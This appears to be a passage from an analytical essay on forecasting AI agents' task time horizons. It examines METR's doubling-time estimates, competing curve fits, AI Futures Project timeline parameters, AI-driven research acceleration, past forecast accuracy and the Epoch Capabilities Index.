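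The proposal's author warned against taking the larger figure literally. The author took it to mean that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's existing baseliners, and that METR needs better baselines to show when AI will match people who are trying their hardest. The stronger human baseline delayed the author's estimated date of human-level horizons only from early to late 2026. But a measure that approaches infinity as two slopes converge will give an early date under a wide range of assumptions, so the similarity of the two dates is weak evidence for the forecast.

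METR's baseliners are a doubtful standard for human reliability. Their measured 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although one might expect around eight because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the measured figure artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to give up, and don't treat it as comparable with the horizons of AI models.

On the proposed measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. Most of that difference could come from the definition alone. If the slopes stay fixed, the formula makes t* proportional to h raised to the power β/(β − γ). With a slope of 0.7 for agents and 0.5 for people, the power is 3.5, which shortens a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9.

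If people persisted longer and succeeded more often on long tasks, their curve would be flatter. With a human slope of 0.35, the power would be 2 and the doubling time 3.4 months. METR could therefore change the doubling time on this measure considerably by paying its baseliners differently. METR's own 50% trend would change much less, because extra successes would affect it only by changing the tasks' average times.

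## Is the growth exponential, and can it be projected to longer tasks?

Time horizons have a single doubling time only if the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line over time. If the line bends, the doubling time changes, and a past average may predict future growth poorly. The trend could be one straight line since 2019, a line that became steeper around 2024, or a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

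The choice matters most for projections to longer tasks. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. In it, a month is 167 working hours and a year is 2,000.

| Assumed pace | One-month horizon | One-year horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | mid-2034 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 | November 2030 |
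| First doubling in 3.6 months, each later one 10% faster | August 2027 | April 2028 | February 2029 |

In the last row, even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

### A new pace or a single jump?

A single exponential trend since 2019 was a poor forecast of later horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. At METR's original doubling time of 212 days, the longest horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The actual figure, measured on a harder task suite, was almost four times as long. METR's TH1.1 trends also show shorter doubling times when they start from later dates.

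*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. It noted that a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by growth near the historical rate, would also fit the data, so the shorter doubling time doesn't prove a lasting change of pace.

A one-time jump in time horizons can look like faster growth for a while. Suppose horizons double every seven months, but one release adds an extra doubling all at once. The average doubling time is then 4.4 months over a year that includes the jump and 5.9 months over three years that include it, even though the underlying pace stays at seven months.

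Later results make it less likely that the faster growth was a single jump. GPT-5, released after o3, had a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1. If that horizon had doubled every seven months from August 2025, it would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026, compared with the 27 hours measured on TH2. This check is rough because the suites differ, but it favours a sustained faster pace.

### Four curves through the same results

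In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested whether the pace is still rising by fitting four curves for ability over time to the TH1.1 results. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

All four versions fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ much more. Moss compared the fits by the probability each version assigned to results left out of the fitting, and the total scores differed by at most about six points on a log scale. In the exponential version, horizons double every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

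| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

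Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. This takes 46 months on the exponential curve and 25 months on the quadratic, an average of about 2.4 months per doubling for the quadratic.

Moss's one-month dates aren't directly comparable with those in the first table because Moss seems to count a month as 30 full days, or 720 hours, rather than 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If horizons doubled every 4.3 months from there, they would reach 167 hours in September 2027 and 720 hours in mid-2028. The later date is much closer to Moss's.

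Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start, so they contain almost no information about such a date. The power law gave no evidence that growth is slowing. Moss acknowledges that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exact.

Kwa replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit those years badly. Kwa guessed that an exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then combined the TH1.0 and TH1.1 data, and the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. But the older models put a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well.

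Moss did not fit two straight lines with a break between them, although that shape looked like a better fit to METR's graph. The choice affects forecasts because a smooth accelerating curve extends a single change of pace into further acceleration, while two straight lines would project the recent pace unchanged.

### Can a horizon become infinite?

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa accepts that there is "a good argument" for faster-than-exponential growth at some point. An agent that could do everything people can do, including projects that take years, would have no finite horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%, however long the task. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an agent ever arrives, horizons must outgrow any exponential before then.

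The argument doesn't establish when this will happen. Horizons could double at a steady pace for decades and start doubling faster only shortly before such an agent is built, or it might never be built. The agent would need to succeed at least half the time on any task that some person or team can complete. Matching METR's baseliners wouldn't be enough, since they often failed long tasks.

An agent could have an infinite time horizon without having infinite ability. If tasks beyond a certain length stopped getting harder for AI, a small improvement could take an agent past that level of difficulty and make its horizon unlimited, even if its ability had grown steadily all along.

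### How hard is each further doubling?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, has a model with a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. Kwa calls this parameter the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". The model relates horizons to effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasting models that used the same quantity. If the factor is 1, every doubling needs the same proportional growth in effective compute. Each doubling needs less growth than the last if the factor is below 1, and more if it is above 1.

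Small differences in this factor add up. Ten doublings from 27 hours would reach tasks that take people about 14 working years. If effective compute grows at a steady rate and the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all ten take 29 months at a factor of 0.95, 36 months at 1 and 45 months at 1.05.

A factor of 0.95 would be hard to detect in recent data. Over three doublings, it would shorten the doubling time by only 14%, from 3.6 months to 3.1. Moss's interval for the doubling time extends 14% below the estimate and 19% above it.

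According to Kwa, changing the parameter can move the model's predicted date for the first Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model also requires an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo lowered this estimate from three years to one year, at 80% success, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's estimated pace of four months per doubling. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

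With a constant doubling time of four months, the time horizon would not reach the new requirement by mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. Reaching a working year from there takes 10.7 doublings, which would take until September 2029. The forecast therefore relies on later doublings taking less time.

By August, the group considered horizons a weak basis for this forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people strongly disagree about how much growth will accelerate. The group added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

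Uplift has an advantage as a scale because it is 1 when AI doesn't help at all, so uplift minus 1 has a natural zero. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a five-month doubling time for uplift minus 1. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the Automated Coder level in May 2028.

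But current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, raising the starting uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the date from around May 2029 to around September 2027.

### Is AI shortening its own doublings?

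AI could shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found this acceleration on AECI, an index of Anthropic's benchmark results, but was uncertain about the cause. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to the same gain on the index, a 1.9-fold speedup would shorten a doubling time of 4.3 months to 2.3 months.

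*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speedup by November. Their new update relied mainly on measures of research ability, uplift and automation instead of time horizons.

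Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The estimate also covers a single company, and Naam's figures for OpenAI show much slower growth in the length of real research tasks that its agents complete. A doubling time of 3.6 months for public models is consistent with some recent acceleration, but it isn't evidence that each doubling will be shorter than the last.

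### What happens beyond 30 hours?

A curve that correctly describes past growth could still fail on longer tasks, because a doubling in task length might not add the same amount of difficulty there. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising almost evenly with the logarithm of human time. They draw a hypothetical conversion function between human time and difficulty, with flat and steep stretches beyond one day in addition to the flat one between two and 30 minutes.

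If some doublings of human task time add more difficulty than others, the doubling time of the time horizon would change even if ability grew at a constant rate. For example, if each doubling beyond 30 hours added half as much difficulty as before, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 1.8 months. If each added twice as much, it would rise to 7.2 months.

Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch, which is that very long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. An hour of debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide between people, because each step depends on the ones before. A day-long task is somewhat easier to split. A month-long software project often benefits from a written design and separate pieces of work, and projects that take years nearly always need them.

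If this were completely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed plans and records than human teams do.

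METR wouldn't count a month-long project as a month-long task if it splits into independent pieces, so there may be few suitable tasks at that length. Cotra mentions a METR colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That would leave out time saved by working in parallel, but it would also change the scale, and horizons measured in team time could have a different doubling time.

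At that length, an agent's horizon would also depend on how much collaboration and feedback the tasks allow, since more help would lengthen it.

Timing people on such tasks would also take a lot of labor. Four attempts at one month-long task would take 668 hours. Four attempts at each of thirty such tasks would take about 20,000 hours, or ten working years, even if nobody gave up. METR would probably have to rely on estimates of human completion time for many of these tasks.

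The choice of long tasks could bias the trend too. Kwa writes in the note for METR that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within one or two years. If METR picks the long tasks that seem most within reach, agents will seem better at long tasks in general than they are.

### How have forecasts turned out?

When Cotra forecast time horizons on 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster recent pace and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

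In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model also succeeded at least once on 14 of the suite's 19 longest software engineering tasks, each of which would take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

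By late November, the longest horizon METR had reported for a public model was 27 hours. The January median was close, but the March revision now looks far too high. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would have required the horizon to double every 3.3 months.

But the new suite makes this a rough test. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months and reached 27 hours in November, they would have been about five hours in February, less than half of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The old estimate may have been too high, or the same models may have shorter horizons on TH2. In either case, the March forecast would look worse than if METR had measured all the models on one reliable suite.

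METR's forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030 was probably too slow. Kwa describes this extrapolation as one of the original study's most important results. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach one month in September 2027 at the recent pace, and in mid-2028 even if growth immediately slowed to one doubling every seven months.

AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. These figures cover several kinds of prediction, so they don't test the shape of the horizon curve alone.

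Naam finds a much larger error when comparing the scenario's horizons with work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. A forecast can therefore be roughly right about the pace on benchmarks and still greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can finish.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

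The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress without using human time. It uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score for each model. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't use an external measure such as minutes, but this also makes its scores harder to interpret. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a model with twice the score isn't twice as capable.

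Forecasters can relate the two measures by fitting a line to models that have both:

ln(horizon) = a + b × (index score)

If the line fits well, equal gains on the index correspond to equal ratios of horizons. Steady gains on the index then correspond to exponential growth in horizons, and faster gains to a shorter doubling time. A good fit supports the idea that the index and horizons measure a similar ability, but neither it nor the close match with Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates makes horizons a ratio scale of that ability.

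Researchers can also use the line to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. But adding new benchmark results can change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, and with it every model's score. Because the formula is exponential, small changes in scores become large changes in horizons. If five points on the index corresponded to one doubling, an error of ten points would put the estimated horizon off by a factor of four.

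Naam's comparison uses estimates of this kind. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's longest *50%* horizon for public models was about the same more than two months later. With a slope of 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of less than seven hours, and a flatter curve would make it even shorter. The index-based estimate is therefore at least about four times too long, unless it covers stronger models than METR's figure. This conversion may explain part of the gap Naam found between benchmarks and work at OpenAI.
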